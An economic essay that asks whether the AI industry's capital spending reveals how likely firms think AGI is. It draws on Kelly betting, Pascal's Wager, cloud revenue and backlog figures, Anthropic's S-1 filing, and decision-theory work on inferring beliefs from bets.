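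The bound fails if the firm can't choose the size of its stake. Suppose a firm worth $4 trillion can either spend $200 billion or stay out, because a smaller budget would have no chance. By the same logarithmic calculation, it should enter if its chance of winning is at least 2.8%, which corresponds to a *p* of 14%. If its chance is between 2.8% and 5%, it should therefore stake a share of its wealth (5%) that is larger than its chance of winning.

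### Capex as a share of what a firm is worth

If Alphabet is worth about $4 trillion, capex of $200 billion is 5% of its value. A Kelly bettor with a *q* of one in five would need a *p* above 25% to stake that much on AGI alone. If ordinary customers paid for half of the equipment, that threshold would fall to 12.5%. Five years of spending, with a present value of about $800 billion, would be 20% of the company's value. A Kelly bettor with the same *q* wouldn't stake that much on AGI alone even if AGI were certain to arrive.

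Alphabet's capex is far larger relative to its cash flow, at 121% of the cash from its operations in the third quarter. A company can keep spending more than it brings in only while it has savings or can raise money. Alphabet can raise a great deal because its existing businesses are very profitable.

Oracle has less room for error. It reported about $21 billion of operating cash flow for its 2025 financial year and spent all of it on capex. Wachter and Wachter forecast capex of $65 billion for 2026 and $105 billion for 2027, which would be 13% and 21% of the company's value if it is worth $500 billion. Oracle would need several times its 2025 cash flow to pay for this without new borrowing or help from customers.

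Meta is somewhere in between. Its long-term debt had more than doubled to $58.7 billion by February 2026, according to Dubach. Dubach also cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending would take 94% of the big firms' operating cash flow after dividends and share buybacks.

Market value overstates what a firm can afford to lose. If investors have already raised Alphabet's share price because they expect AI to succeed, a failure would erase that gain as well as the money spent.

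Andy Wu of Harvard Business School, interviewed in December 2025 for the Harvard Gazette's *Should U.S. be worried about AI bubble?*, thought the largest technology companies would lose little if AI disappointed. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would make less from cloud computing but would still have many other customers. He thought the most exposed companies were those that build models and the specialist data-centre firms that borrow to serve them. OpenAI had promised contracts worth $100 billion to several suppliers, far more than its revenue could cover, and some of those suppliers had borrowed because of its promises. Wu said this before the five big firms' capital spending roughly doubled, so his view of them is now somewhat less reassuring.

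The Kelly rule may not apply to a company like Alphabet, because the wealth at stake belongs to its shareholders. If a pension fund keeps 2% of its money in Alphabet and Alphabet bets half its value, the fund has bet only 1% of its money, so it could follow the Kelly rule strictly and still approve. The bound would then apply to the fund's whole stake in AGI, which is large for an ordinary index fund because it includes shares in Microsoft, Nvidia and every other company in the fund that depends on AI.

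The people who decide may be less diversified than the owners. Executives can lose their jobs and reputations, and Mark Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of the votes at Meta, has most of his fortune in its shares. A Kelly bettor in his position would limit Meta's bets much more than an index fund would. His willingness to risk $200 billion suggests that he is either more confident or less cautious than that bettor.

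### Why Anthropic buys less than its forecasts suggest

In February 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was at least 95% sure AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and that his hunch was one to three years. Patel asked why, in that case, Anthropic wasn't buying as much computing power as it could get.

Amodei replied that he was much less sure when the revenue would arrive. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold each year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But a company has to reserve data centres a year or two ahead, and he gave the example of buying $1 trillion of computing a year for five years. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".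 If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach $250 billion by the end of 2027, and a one-year delay would leave it at $100 billion.

The Kelly rule leads to a similar conclusion. In Amodei's simplified model of the industry, $100 billion of computing brings in $150 billion of revenue, a net gain of 50 cents on the dollar. If the firm lost its whole outlay whenever the revenue failed to arrive on time, a Kelly bettor who was 80% sure of the revenue would stake 40% of their wealth, and one who was 95% sure would stake 85%. A bettor following the rule never stakes everything on an uncertain outcome, and $5 trillion was many times what Anthropic was worth.

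Patel was not persuaded. He thought real geniuses in a data centre would easily be worth $5 trillion of computing. If existing businesses were slow to hire them, they could start their own companies or improve the next AI. Amodei asked whether spending $1 trillion a year would achieve much more than spending $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was spending a trillion. Amodei accepted there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

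Patel also suggested that Amodei's caution would suit someone who thought AI was ten years from earning trillions. Amodei disagreed, saying he found it hard to see how AI revenue could fail to reach trillions of dollars before 2030. He has an obvious interest in describing a smaller budget as prudent, and he claimed that some competitors had not "written down the spreadsheet". But his arithmetic is sound, and it shows how a firm with a very high *p* can spend less than a firm with a lower one. Dubach remarks that the companies spending three times as much as Anthropic apparently think they have found the hedge Amodei couldn't. Alphabet does have a hedge in the profits from its search business.

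### Is it Pascal's Wager?

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should live as believers, because an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any finite sacrifice if there is any chance that God exists. In January 2026, Noah Smith wrote that "Pascal's Wager is not a business model", in reply to the OpenAI staff who had dismissed his worries about the business side.

Smith objects mainly to the prize. He finds the idea of a sudden and permanent victory fanciful, though he thinks AI will probably become better than people at most or all reasoning tasks, which is close to AGI in the sense used here. He also doubts that the companies then discussing investing tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI, including Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, were counting on such a victory. If he is right about them, their investment needs another explanation, and the Wager describes some of OpenAI's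 staff better than its backers.

Philosophers disagree about whether tiny chances of huge payoffs should guide anyone's choices. In Nick Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with a fabulous reward. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying, so the mugger offers more. If Pascal puts the chance that the mugger is honest at one in a quadrillion, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value once the promised reward is worth more than a quadrillion wallets. The mugger can always name a larger sum, so a strict follower of expected value seems open to robbery by anyone who promises enough.

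Bradley Monton (2019) responds that people should ignore sufficiently small probabilities, and suggests a threshold of about one in two quadrillion for himself. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a tiny increase in probability that crosses it could turn a worthless gamble into an irresistible one.

Hayden Wilkinson (2022), in "In Defence of Fanaticism", argues that the alternatives to following tiny probabilities of huge benefits are worse. A 99.9% chance of a benefit a thousand times as large seems better than a certain benefit. Reducing the probability by a further thousandth of itself and multiplying the benefit by a thousand again also seems to be an improvement. After about 4,600 such steps the chance is down to 1%, and the steps can continue until it is as small as anyone likes. A person who prefers the original certain benefit must reject one of the steps or deny that a series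 of improvements adds up to an improvement.

Wilkinson's argument is about moral value, which might have no upper limit. It is harder to apply to money, because a firm can't earn more than its customers can pay and because each extra dollar matters less to someone who already has a fortune.

A 5% chance of AGI is also far higher than the mugger's. A drug candidate entering trials is only about twice as likely to succeed. Even the 1% chance of winning in the running example is trillions of times greater than Monton's threshold. Anyone who refused to act on probabilities of that size would have no reason to insure a house. The objection to tiny probabilities therefore doesn't apply to a firm that has good grounds for its 5% estimate.

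The grounds for the probability matter, though, because there is no record of past AGI projects from which to calculate a success rate. If the true figure were 0.5%, the $200 billion bet would have an expected payoff of only $100 billion. An enthusiast could make the bet look worthwhile again by raising the prize from $20 trillion to $200 trillion. This is the method of Pascal's mugger, and even an argument that began with respectable odds can end up using it. The best protection is to estimate the prize, and justify that estimate, before discussing the probability.

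### What would money be worth after AGI?

A dollar won after AGI may be worth less to the firm's owners than the analysis so far has assumed, since it has discounted that dollar only for the wait. If AGI made goods and services so abundant that shareholders were much richer anyway, they would have less use for the winnings, and if it led to a new system of property, the winnings might buy nothing.

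A dollar could also be worth more to someone who lives on wages if AGI arrives, because they might lose their job just as AI companies became enormously profitable. For that person, AI shares work like insurance, because they pay out most when other income falls.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this idea. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity that raises total consumption by 50%. A typical household's share of that total halves, so it consumes 25% less than before. Dividends from AI companies rise from 15% to 32% of all dividends, so each dollar of AI dividends becomes $3.20, while each dollar of other dividends becomes $1.20. Because the household is fairly averse to risk, it values an extra dollar about three times as much after its loss as before.

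In the model, investors therefore pay a great deal for AI shares even when a singularity is unlikely. With a 1% chance each year, AI shares sell for 26.5 times their dividends and other shares for 13.3 times. With a 0.5% chance, the figures are 15.5 and 11.1. The premium shrinks if a singularity might also cause human extinction, since shares can't help anyone then. If the annual chance is 1% and 20% of singularities cause extinction, AI shares sell for 20.5 times their dividends and other shares for 12 times.

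Chen, who works at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write everything except the preface and an appendix. He warns in the preface that one proposition, about households blocking AI development, is incorrect as written. The error doesn't affect the share prices, but they depend heavily on numbers chosen for illustration, such as the halving of the household's share.

Under the same assumptions, the owners' circumstances could matter a great deal to a firm. If the owners valued a dollar after AGI about three times as much as a dollar today, the break-even *p* in the running example would fall from 5% to about 1.6%. If AGI instead doubled the consumption of equally risk-averse owners, they would value an extra dollar only a sixteenth as much as they do today, and the break-even *p* would rise to 80%.

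Wealthy people own most shares, and many already live largely on investments, so they would probably be closer to the second group. The workers who most need the insurance own few shares or none. Workers with pensions fall between the two.

Even an investor who wants the insurance has no reason to want Alphabet to outspend Amazon, since owning shares in both protects the investor whichever company wins. But in Chen's model, founders and early investors hold much of the valuable AI stock, and the public can't buy it. An investor who wanted protection would gain if Alphabet's spending took profits from companies whose shares the public can't buy.

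## Could ordinary demand for AI explain the spending?

Ordinary demand here means whatever customers will pay for AI that isn't AGI, including better versions of today's products. If customers such as banks and software companies would repay Alphabet's $200 billion by renting its computers, the company could spend the money with a *p* of zero, and it wouldn't be making a long-odds bet. People who infer a belief in AGI from the spending assume that ordinary profits wouldn't cover it. So do people who reply that a small chance of a vast prize is enough to justify it.

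### The claim that only AGI could repay it

In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, David Cahn (2025) argued that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the investments that companies were then proposing for the next decade, amid talk of data centres drawing 100 or even 250 gigawatts. He imagined a "market-implied AGI probability" that depends on total data-centre capex, and compared it with the probability that scientists would estimate from first principles. He thought the two were diverging, because prominent researchers were moving their AGI forecasts later while spending grew.

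Cahn's market-implied probability of AGI depends only on capex, but capex also responds to sales. When Cahn wrote, ChatGPT was bringing in a little over $12 billion a year and Anthropic a little over $5 billion. If a cloud company signed more customers and built more data centres for them, the market-implied probability would rise even though nobody had changed their mind about AGI. Cahn also suggested that the investment rush might make AGI less likely over ten to twenty years, by drawing researchers out of universities and concentrating money on one approach. If so, higher capex could accompany a lower probability of AGI.

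A calculation based on Wachter and Wachter's capex figures gives the claim a number. The five largest spenders will have bought about $2.45 trillion of assets between 2024 and 2027. If these lose a quarter of their value each year, about $1.67 trillion will be left at the end of 2027. The owners then need enough profit to replace the value that wears out and to earn a return on the rest:

gross profit needed = (depreciation rate + required return) × value of the equipment

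Gross profit here is revenue minus running costs such as electricity and staff, before depreciation. With depreciation of 25% and a required return of 15%, the firms need gross profit equal to 40% of $1.67 trillion, or about $667 billion a year. Of that, $417 billion replaces worn-out equipment and $250 billion is the return.

| Depreciation each year | Required return | Equipment left at end of 2027 | Gross profit needed each year |
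|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15% | $1.67 trillion | $667 billion |
| 25% | 8% | $1.67 trillion | $551 billion |
| 15% | 15% | $2 trillion | $600 billion |
| 15% | 8% | $2 trillion | $460 billion |

Slower depreciation helps less than one might expect, because the firms then have more equipment on which they must earn a return. They were already investing about $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023. If they would have spent that much anyway, and AI has to pay only for the rest, the first row falls to about $540 billion and the last to about $350 billion.

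### From large profits to AGI

Supporters of the argument compare the $667 billion with the wages of Americans whose jobs AI could assist, which they estimate at about $8.5 trillion a year. If AI sellers kept a third of what their customers saved on wages, the savings would have to reach $2 trillion, or 24% of those wages, for the sellers to receive $667 billion. If the sellers kept only 2.2%, Nordhaus's historical average, even replacing every one of those workers wouldn't be enough.

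Savings of $2 trillion would be between 6% and 7% of American output. In a 2024 paper, the economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to produce a productivity gain of about a ninth of that over ten years. The comparison with American wages is too strict, though, because the firms sell worldwide and some of the profit will come from better advertising instead of lower payrolls.

So far the argument shows that the firms need large profits. The step to AGI requires the further premise that nothing less could produce those profits, and the 24% figure doesn't support that premise. An accounting firm that saved 24% would need 76 accountants to do the work of 100, whereas AGI could do most of the work of all 100.

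Supporters reply that open-weight models follow the leaders closely and cost far less, so competition will remove the profits unless AGI arrives and the leaders stay ahead. On this view, there is no middle outcome in which AI is useful and moderately profitable. This is a serious worry for a company that sells access to its own model, but less so for Amazon, which can rent out the computers that open models run on. Amazon would suffer if the industry built so many data centres that rents collapsed, which could happen with or without AGI.

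The firms need $667 billion on average, but the calculation also can't show that they think it likely. A firm that saw an 80% chance of $300 billion a year and a 20% chance of $2.1 trillion would expect about $660 billion on average, while thinking the lower figure four times as likely as the higher one. The firms may also be wrong. Investors in fibre-optic cable in the 1990s lost their money even though they were right about the internet.

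### How fast revenue has grown

Laboratories usually report a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Some of the published figures come from the companies and others from anonymous sources.

| Date | Laboratory | Run rate | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of July 2026 | Anthropic | Over $65 billion | One unnamed source |
| End of September 2026 | Anthropic | $71 billion | The company |
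| End of September 2026 | OpenAI | Close to $50 billion | Its finance chief |
| End of October 2026 | Anthropic | $81 billion | The company |
| End of November 2026 | OpenAI | About $50 billion | Unnamed sources |

Anthropic's July figure comes from Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), and its later figures come from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Both OpenAI figures come from a Wall Street Journal story that the Hindustan Times carried as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. The two laboratories' combined revenue has grown from about $17 billion a year when Cahn wrote to about $130 billion.

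According to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a bearish market commentary, a $70 billion figure for OpenAI's run rate circulated in late September, and the drop to $50 billion reflected revenue that partners collect. OpenAI then said it expected to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year, but its sales stalled after a lukewarm response to GPT-6.2. One of the Journal's sources put November sales nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook.

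A stall at one laboratory doesn't necessarily mean that demand for AI has stalled, since Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October alone. Companies can move their spending from one laboratory to another, and a cloud firm that serves both may see little change in its business.

In July, The Economist warned in an article republished by Mint that the spending could still bring investors disappointing returns, and reported that the biggest AI firms' shares had fallen by 15% since June. It expected America's biggest technology companies to spend $1.4 trillion in 2027, and said they had already borrowed more than $400 billion in 2026. The cloud businesses have grown faster since then, based on third-quarter revenue in Qian's *Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet Cloud Comparison* and the previous quarter's growth in The Korea Times' *Big Tech earnings to test AI boom amid market turmoil* (2026).

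| Cloud business | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Growth on a year earlier | Growth in the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | $46.0 billion | 39% | 37% |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% | 42% |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% | 82% |

These sales can't be added to the laboratories' revenue, because the laboratories spend much of their revenue on cloud computing.

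Cloud profits give a rough test of the $667 billion. After depreciation, the requirement is $250 billion a year. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet account for nearly three-quarters of the five firms' capex, so their share of that is about $185 billion. Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses earned operating profits at an annual rate of $116 billion in the third quarter. If Azure's margin is similar to Google's, the three cloud businesses together earn about $164 billion a year. Some of that profit comes from older equipment and from customers with no interest in AI, so it can't all count towards the $185 billion.

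According to Qian, Andy Jassy expects Amazon's cloud revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. If all three businesses grew by 40% in each of those years and kept their margins, their annual profits would rise by about $157 billion, most of the $185 billion. None of this growth has to come from AGI. But it would require more data centres after 2027, and it might not happen if the laboratories cut back.

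### Backlogs and shortages

Cloud firms also publish a backlog, the value of contracts they have signed but not yet delivered. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet together had a backlog of nearly $1.7 trillion in October, The Korea Times reported, compared with planned spending of up to $600 billion in 2026. Google Cloud's share was $560.8 billion, and it expects to deliver more than 55% of that within two years. That would average at least $154 billion a year, compared with a current revenue rate of $123 billion a year.

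Teleborsa's *Big Tech, Microsoft batte le attese col cloud* (2026) reported that Microsoft's backlog was $677 billion, 73% higher than a year earlier. But the backlog had not grown since June, and new bookings fell by 12%, according to Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026). Microsoft is delivering on old contracts about as fast as it signs new ones. One quarter isn't much evidence, since a single large contract can change bookings a lot.

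Customers also want more computing power than the firms can supply. *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) describes all three clouds as short of capacity, and Alphabet has been buying computing power from other companies to serve its customers. Anthropic states in its S-1, the document it filed before selling shares to the public, that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available computing power.

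The same filing shows that ordinary demand explains only part of the shortage. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at most 27% of its computing budget on serving paying customers and at least 66% on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The company could have served more customers by doing less research, so some of the shortage reflects what Anthropic hopes its next models will be worth.

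### Who pays the laboratories' bills?

Anthropic has committed $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, and OpenAI about $750 billion. The two add up to $1.65 trillion, close to the three cloud firms' whole backlog, although the laboratories owe much of it to other suppliers such as Broadcom and Oracle. Anthropic alone has promised Google at least $114.5 billion, equal to a fifth of Google Cloud's backlog.

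A cloud firm with a contract like this can build without having an opinion about AGI. Amazon only needs to believe that Anthropic will pay the $110 billion or more it has promised by 2036. But Anthropic's ability to pay depends on its revenue and on funding from investors, who may be counting on AGI.

Customers cover a larger share of costs at Anthropic than at OpenAI. OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter and an operating loss of $10.9 billion (Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*, citing the Wall Street Journal). Its revenue covered a little under half of its costs, and the rest had to come from money it had raised. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter. In the first half of the year, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar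 of revenue after the direct cost of serving customers, up from 12 cents a year before.

Anthropic's future bills are much larger than its present ones. About $452 billion of its commitments fall due before the end of 2030, which is roughly $106 billion a year and more than its entire revenue at October's run rate. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic can't leave most of its contracts, even though its customers can leave at any time. The largest exception is a deal with SpaceXAI worth up to $120.5 billion, which Anthropic can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

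The Financial Times' Unhedged newsletter estimated how much revenue would justify the commitments, and Mint's *Anthropic's $1 trillion AI bet* sets out the steps. Unhedged added $150–175 billion of commitments whose exact cost isn't yet known to the $901 billion and rounded the total down to $1 trillion. It then required a 20% return, or $200 billion a year after tax. With a tax rate of 17% and an operating margin of 40%, earning that much would take about $602 billion of annual revenue, more than Alphabet or Apple brings in.

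This figure is probably much too high. Most of the $1 trillion pays for computing that Anthropic will use over many years, and the newsletter said it was assuming that all of it was invested capital. A company that rents a computer pays the rent out of revenue before calculating profit, so requiring a further 20% return on the rent counts the cost twice. If Anthropic spent $106 billion a year on computing and nothing else, it would need revenue of about $177 billion to earn a 40% margin. Salaries and marketing would raise that figure, but Anthropic would be aiming for two or three times its October run rate instead of seven times.

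### Cloud sellers, Meta and the laboratories

Cahn thought Microsoft and Amazon were increasingly trying to get customers to adopt AI, while Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave were going "all in" on a strategy that only AGI could explain. Investors have since made a similar distinction, according to Axios' *AI's bottomless pit problem*. Strong cloud sales and signed contracts lifted the shares of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, while Meta and SpaceX fell as investors worried about their spending.

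Meta has few outside customers for its computing, so it has no large backlog to show investors. But most of its income comes from advertising, and better AI can raise that income by choosing posts and advertisements people are more likely to click on. Meta's third-quarter revenue grew faster than analysts expected, but its shares fell nearly 7% the day after it reported the results because it planned to spend more. An outsider can't tell from Meta's accounts how much of a new data centre is for advertising rather than superintelligence. Zuckerberg's statements are better evidence of what the spending is for than the lack of customers.

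Oracle fits Cahn's second group less well because it relies heavily on OpenAI as a customer. A company could build for OpenAI even if it thought AGI was a century away, so Oracle's spending is better evidence of its trust in OpenAI's ability to pay than of its view of AGI.

The laboratories say they aim to build AGI or something like it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as the core of Anthropic's business plan. He notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Yet The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic also has more than 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 in a year. A laboratory that cares mainly about AGI can still earn enough from ordinary products to pay for a good deal of its computing.

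The economist Jason Furman, interviewed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Who'll Win AI Race?*, thinks the laboratories' valuations and capital spending look like a bid for a "winner-take-most" market, but he doubts they will get one. If models keep improving, he suggests, the very best may matter to fewer and fewer people, just as most drivers have little use for a car that can do 500 miles an hour. Ordinary demand could then keep growing while fewer customers will pay for the newest model, which would favour firms that rent out computers over firms that sell models.

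The cloud firms' dealings with their rivals also fit ordinary demand better than a winner-take-all race. Google and Microsoft both sell computing power to Anthropic while competing with it, and SpaceXAI will rent it chips for about $3.1 billion a month. A firm that thought the first to build AGI would take the whole market should hesitate to strengthen a competitor. Google's case is less clear because it owns part of Anthropic and would share in its success.

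### Splitting the spending in two

Let *R* be the present value of the profits that a firm's spending would bring if AGI never arrived. Adding it to the break-even condition gives

*R* + *p* × *q* × *V* ≥ *C*

The smallest *p* that justifies the spending is now (*C* − *R*) / (*q* × *V*). In the running example, this break-even *p* falls as ordinary profits rise.

| Ordinary profits (*R*) | Amount the prize must cover | Break-even *p* |
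|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $200 billion | 5% |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | 2.5% |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | 1.25% |
| $200 billion | Nothing | 0% |

A firm can still be betting on AGI when ordinary profits cover its total spending. Suppose ordinary customers would pay $180 billion for the use of the first $150 billion of data centres, but only $20 billion for the use of the other $50 billion. Ordinary profits then equal the $200 billion budget, and the table gives a break-even *p* of zero. But a firm that gave AGI no chance would have stopped at $150 billion and made a net profit of $30 billion. A firm would build the rest only if that added at least $30 billion to the expected prize.

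The firm would therefore spend part of its budget even if *p* were zero, while the rest makes sense only because of the prize. Only the rest is evidence about *p*. In this example it is a quarter of the budget, and ordinary customers still repay some of it.

The same servers can answer customers' questions and train new models at different times. Anthropic's accounts separate these two uses but don't isolate the bet on AGI, because a laboratory that stopped research would soon lose its ordinary customers to a better model. If Amazon spent $60 billion on data centres for Anthropic, and Anthropic used them as it did in early 2026, about $40 billion would go to training, research and internal use. Some unknown fraction of that would depend on the prize, and the relevant *p* would be that of Anthropic and its investors, not Amazon's.

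## What can be inferred about probability from spending?

Even if an outsider could separate the capex that ordinary customers will repay from the capex that makes sense only as a bet on AGI, they couldn't tell from the size of that bet how likely the firms think AGI is.

In the raffle with five equal firms, total spending is four-fifths of the pot, *p* × *V*. The five largest spenders' capex for 2024 to 2027 comes to about $2.45 trillion, including forecasts for the last two years. If the whole sum were a bet on AGI, the pot would be $2.45 trillion divided by 0.8, or $3.06 trillion. Many pairs of *p* and *V* multiply to that amount.

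| *p* | Prize (*V*) that gives the same spending |
|---|---|
| 100% | $3.1 trillion |
| 50% | $6.1 trillion |
| 5% | $61 trillion |
| 1% | $306 trillion |

Even exact figures for every firm's budget wouldn't reveal *p*, because *p* and *V* enter the formula only as a product. In a horse race, the bookmaker posts the payout, so a bet indicates how likely the gambler thinks a win is. If a gambler who cares only about expected winnings puts $10 on a horse at 20 to 1, he must think it has at least one chance in 21 of winning. AI spending doesn't allow the same inference, because AGI has no posted payout.

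### Separating beliefs from stakes

Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage tried to measure people's beliefs by their bets. In 1954 Savage proved that if a person's choices are consistent in certain ways, a set of probabilities and a scale of values can explain those choices. The probabilities seem to be unique only if we assume that a given payoff is worth the same to the person whatever happens.

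*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) discusses a counterexample that Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Suppose he thinks her chances of survival are even, and that money would be worth half as much to him without her. He would be indifferent between winning $100 if she lives and $200 if she dies. An observer who assumed that a dollar was worth the same to him either way would conclude that he put her chances at two in three.

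More bets wouldn't correct the mistake. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) shows that one can change the probabilities and adjust the values to compensate without changing any choice. A person who gives an event an even chance behaves exactly like someone who gives it one chance in three but cares twice as much about payoffs when it happens. The economist Edi Karni concluded that Savage's unique probabilities rest on a convention that no choice can confirm.

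AGI is the kind of event that causes this problem, because a dollar might be worth much more or much less to a firm's owners afterwards. An outsider looking at AI capex also doesn't know how many dollars are at stake, whereas Mr Smith's observer does.

Ramsey's method relied on an event that the person doesn't care about apart from the bet, such as a coin toss. AGI isn't one. Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, proposed comparing a person's actual preferences with those they would have if the probabilities were given. An interviewer could ask a chief executive what the company would spend if AGI had a known 50% chance. If the answer were ten times the present budget, and budgets rose in proportion to *p*, the executive's own *p* would be 5%. But this relies on what the executive says about an imaginary case. Baccelli thinks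 any complete solution must likewise use more than choices as evidence.

Jacques Drèze looked instead at people who can influence the event, as he discussed at length in *Decision theory with moral hazard and state-dependent preferences* (1987). A firm that can make AGI more likely is one example. Suppose it would pay up to $40 billion for research that raised the chance of AGI by one percentage point and left *q* unchanged. Then *q* × *V* must be $40 billion divided by 0.01, or $4 trillion. If the firm would also pay up to $200 billion for its place in the race, *p* must be $200 billion divided by $4 trillion, or 5%.

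An outsider can't observe those two payments separately, because the same data centre may both bring AGI closer and improve the firm's chance of winning. The outsider would also need to know how much the firm expected its research to achieve. Baccelli argues that an agent's ability to influence an event isn't, in general, enough to reveal the agent's beliefs about it.

Economists face the same difficulty with much smaller sums. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski 2004) uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Many proposers offer half, and experimenters often attribute this to a preference for fairness. But a selfish player dividing $100 will also offer $50 if he thinks the chance of acceptance rises steadily from zero to certainty as the offer rises from nothing to $100. Manski combines two kinds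 of motive with three kinds of expectation, and four of the six combinations lead to an even split.

Researchers often avoid this problem by assuming that people's expectations are correct, which Manski considers implausible in most cases. An analyst could do the same here by taking *p* from a published forecast and using the capex to estimate *V*. With a forecast of 50%, the prize would be $6.1 trillion. But the firms may not believe the forecast, and because this estimate assumes the 50%, the capex couldn't also serve as evidence for it.

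Manski would rather ask people for their probabilities than infer them from behavior. Researchers have done this in surveys since the early 1990s for events such as losing a job or being a victim of crime. Chief executives are harder to survey because their answers about AGI could affect their company's share price or next round of funding.

### How Wachter and Wachter read the spending

Wachter and Wachter make the most careful attempt to infer beliefs from AI capital spending, but they mostly avoid the question of probability. They treat the spending from 2024 to 2027 as a response to a jump in AI productivity that has already happened.

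In the model, the AI sector's output depends on its productivity and its capital (data centres and equipment). Each extra dollar of capital adds less output than the one before. Firms invest until the output from the last dollar just covers that dollar's depreciation and required return. If productivity rises by some factor, the amount of capital worth owning rises by the same factor.

The five firms spent $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced what wore out, at 25% a year, they owned $620 billion of capital. Let *m* be the factor by which productivity jumped. The firms then had to expand their capital from $620 billion to *m* times that amount, replace the first year's depreciation on the old stock, and replace three years' depreciation on the larger one. Total investment is

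$620 billion × (*m* − 1 + 0.25 + 0.75*m*)

Setting this equal to the $2,452 billion of capex gives an *m* of about 2.7. The required return doesn't affect the result, because it limits the old stock and the new one equally, but depreciation does. With depreciation at 15% a year, the same method gives only a 2.2-fold jump, although Wachter and Wachter keep 2.7 as their main figure.

Firms may also invest in the hope of a jump to come. Wachter and Wachter capture this with a term they call Ω:

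Ω = (1 − *p*) + *p* × *e*^((1−α)ξ)

Here *p* is the chance, in the coming year, of a productivity jump, which need not be AGI, and *e*^ξ is the size of the jump. Capital's share in production, α, is one-third, so the last part of the formula is the jump's size raised to the power of two-thirds. The capital worth owning is proportional to Ω raised to the power of 1.5.

For the years before 2028, they set *p* close to zero, so Ω equals 1. This attributes all capex up to 2027 to the first jump and none to the chance of another. They raise *p* to an assumed 50% for 2028 and 2029, which gives a 25% chance of no further jumps, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. By 2030, the AI sector would account for 8%, 19% or 39% of output in these three cases.

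The high probability lasts only two years in the model, partly to keep the model workable. If a 50% yearly chance of such a jump lasted forever, the AI sector's expected growth would exceed the discount rate and its value would be infinite.

According to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, this kind of analysis is a good measure of AI firms' beliefs if one accepts its assumptions about market power and the probability of a boom. The title describes a future boom, but in the model the firms are responding to one they have already seen.

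### Different probabilities, the same investment

Wachter and Wachter's 50% chance of a 2.7-fold jump can't be checked from how much the firms invest in 2028, because a smaller chance of a bigger jump could lead to the same investment. With a 50% chance of a 2.7-fold jump, Ω is about 1.47, and the firms want 78% more capital than they would without that chance. They would invest about $1.7 trillion in 2028 to get it, before adjustment costs.

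| Chance of a jump next year | Size of the jump | Ω |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7-fold | 1.47 |
| 10% | 13.5-fold | 1.47 |
| 5% | 33-fold | 1.47 |
| 1% | 330-fold | 1.47 |

The reason is again a product. Rearranging the formula gives

Ω − 1 = *p* × (*e*^((1−α)ξ) − 1)

The first row gives 0.5 × 0.93, and the third gives 0.05 × 9.3. The jump has to grow slightly faster than *p* shrinks, because a firm can't add equipment until after the jump, so output at first rises by less than productivity.

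The capex up to 2027 could also be a bet on a future jump in productivity. If productivity hasn't jumped at all, and the firms expanded their capital 2.7-fold only because they hoped it would, Ω would have to be 1.93. Either a 50% yearly chance of a 4.9-fold jump or a 5% yearly chance of an 87-fold jump would give that value. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that if firms were investing partly in anticipation, the jump that has already happened must be smaller than 2.7-fold. The same $2.45 trillion is therefore consistent with a *p* of zero, 5% or 50%, depending on how much of the improvement the firms think they have already seen.

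### A probability from share prices

Wachter and Wachter do estimate a probability for the years after 2030, but from stock prices. In May 2026 the companies in the S&P 500 index were worth about 94 times their yearly dividends, a dividend yield of about 1%. If investors require a return of 8% a year after inflation, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. A yearly chance *p* of a 2.7-fold jump adds 1.7 × *p* to expected growth. For this to equal 7%, *p* must be about 4%, or about one chance in three over ten years.

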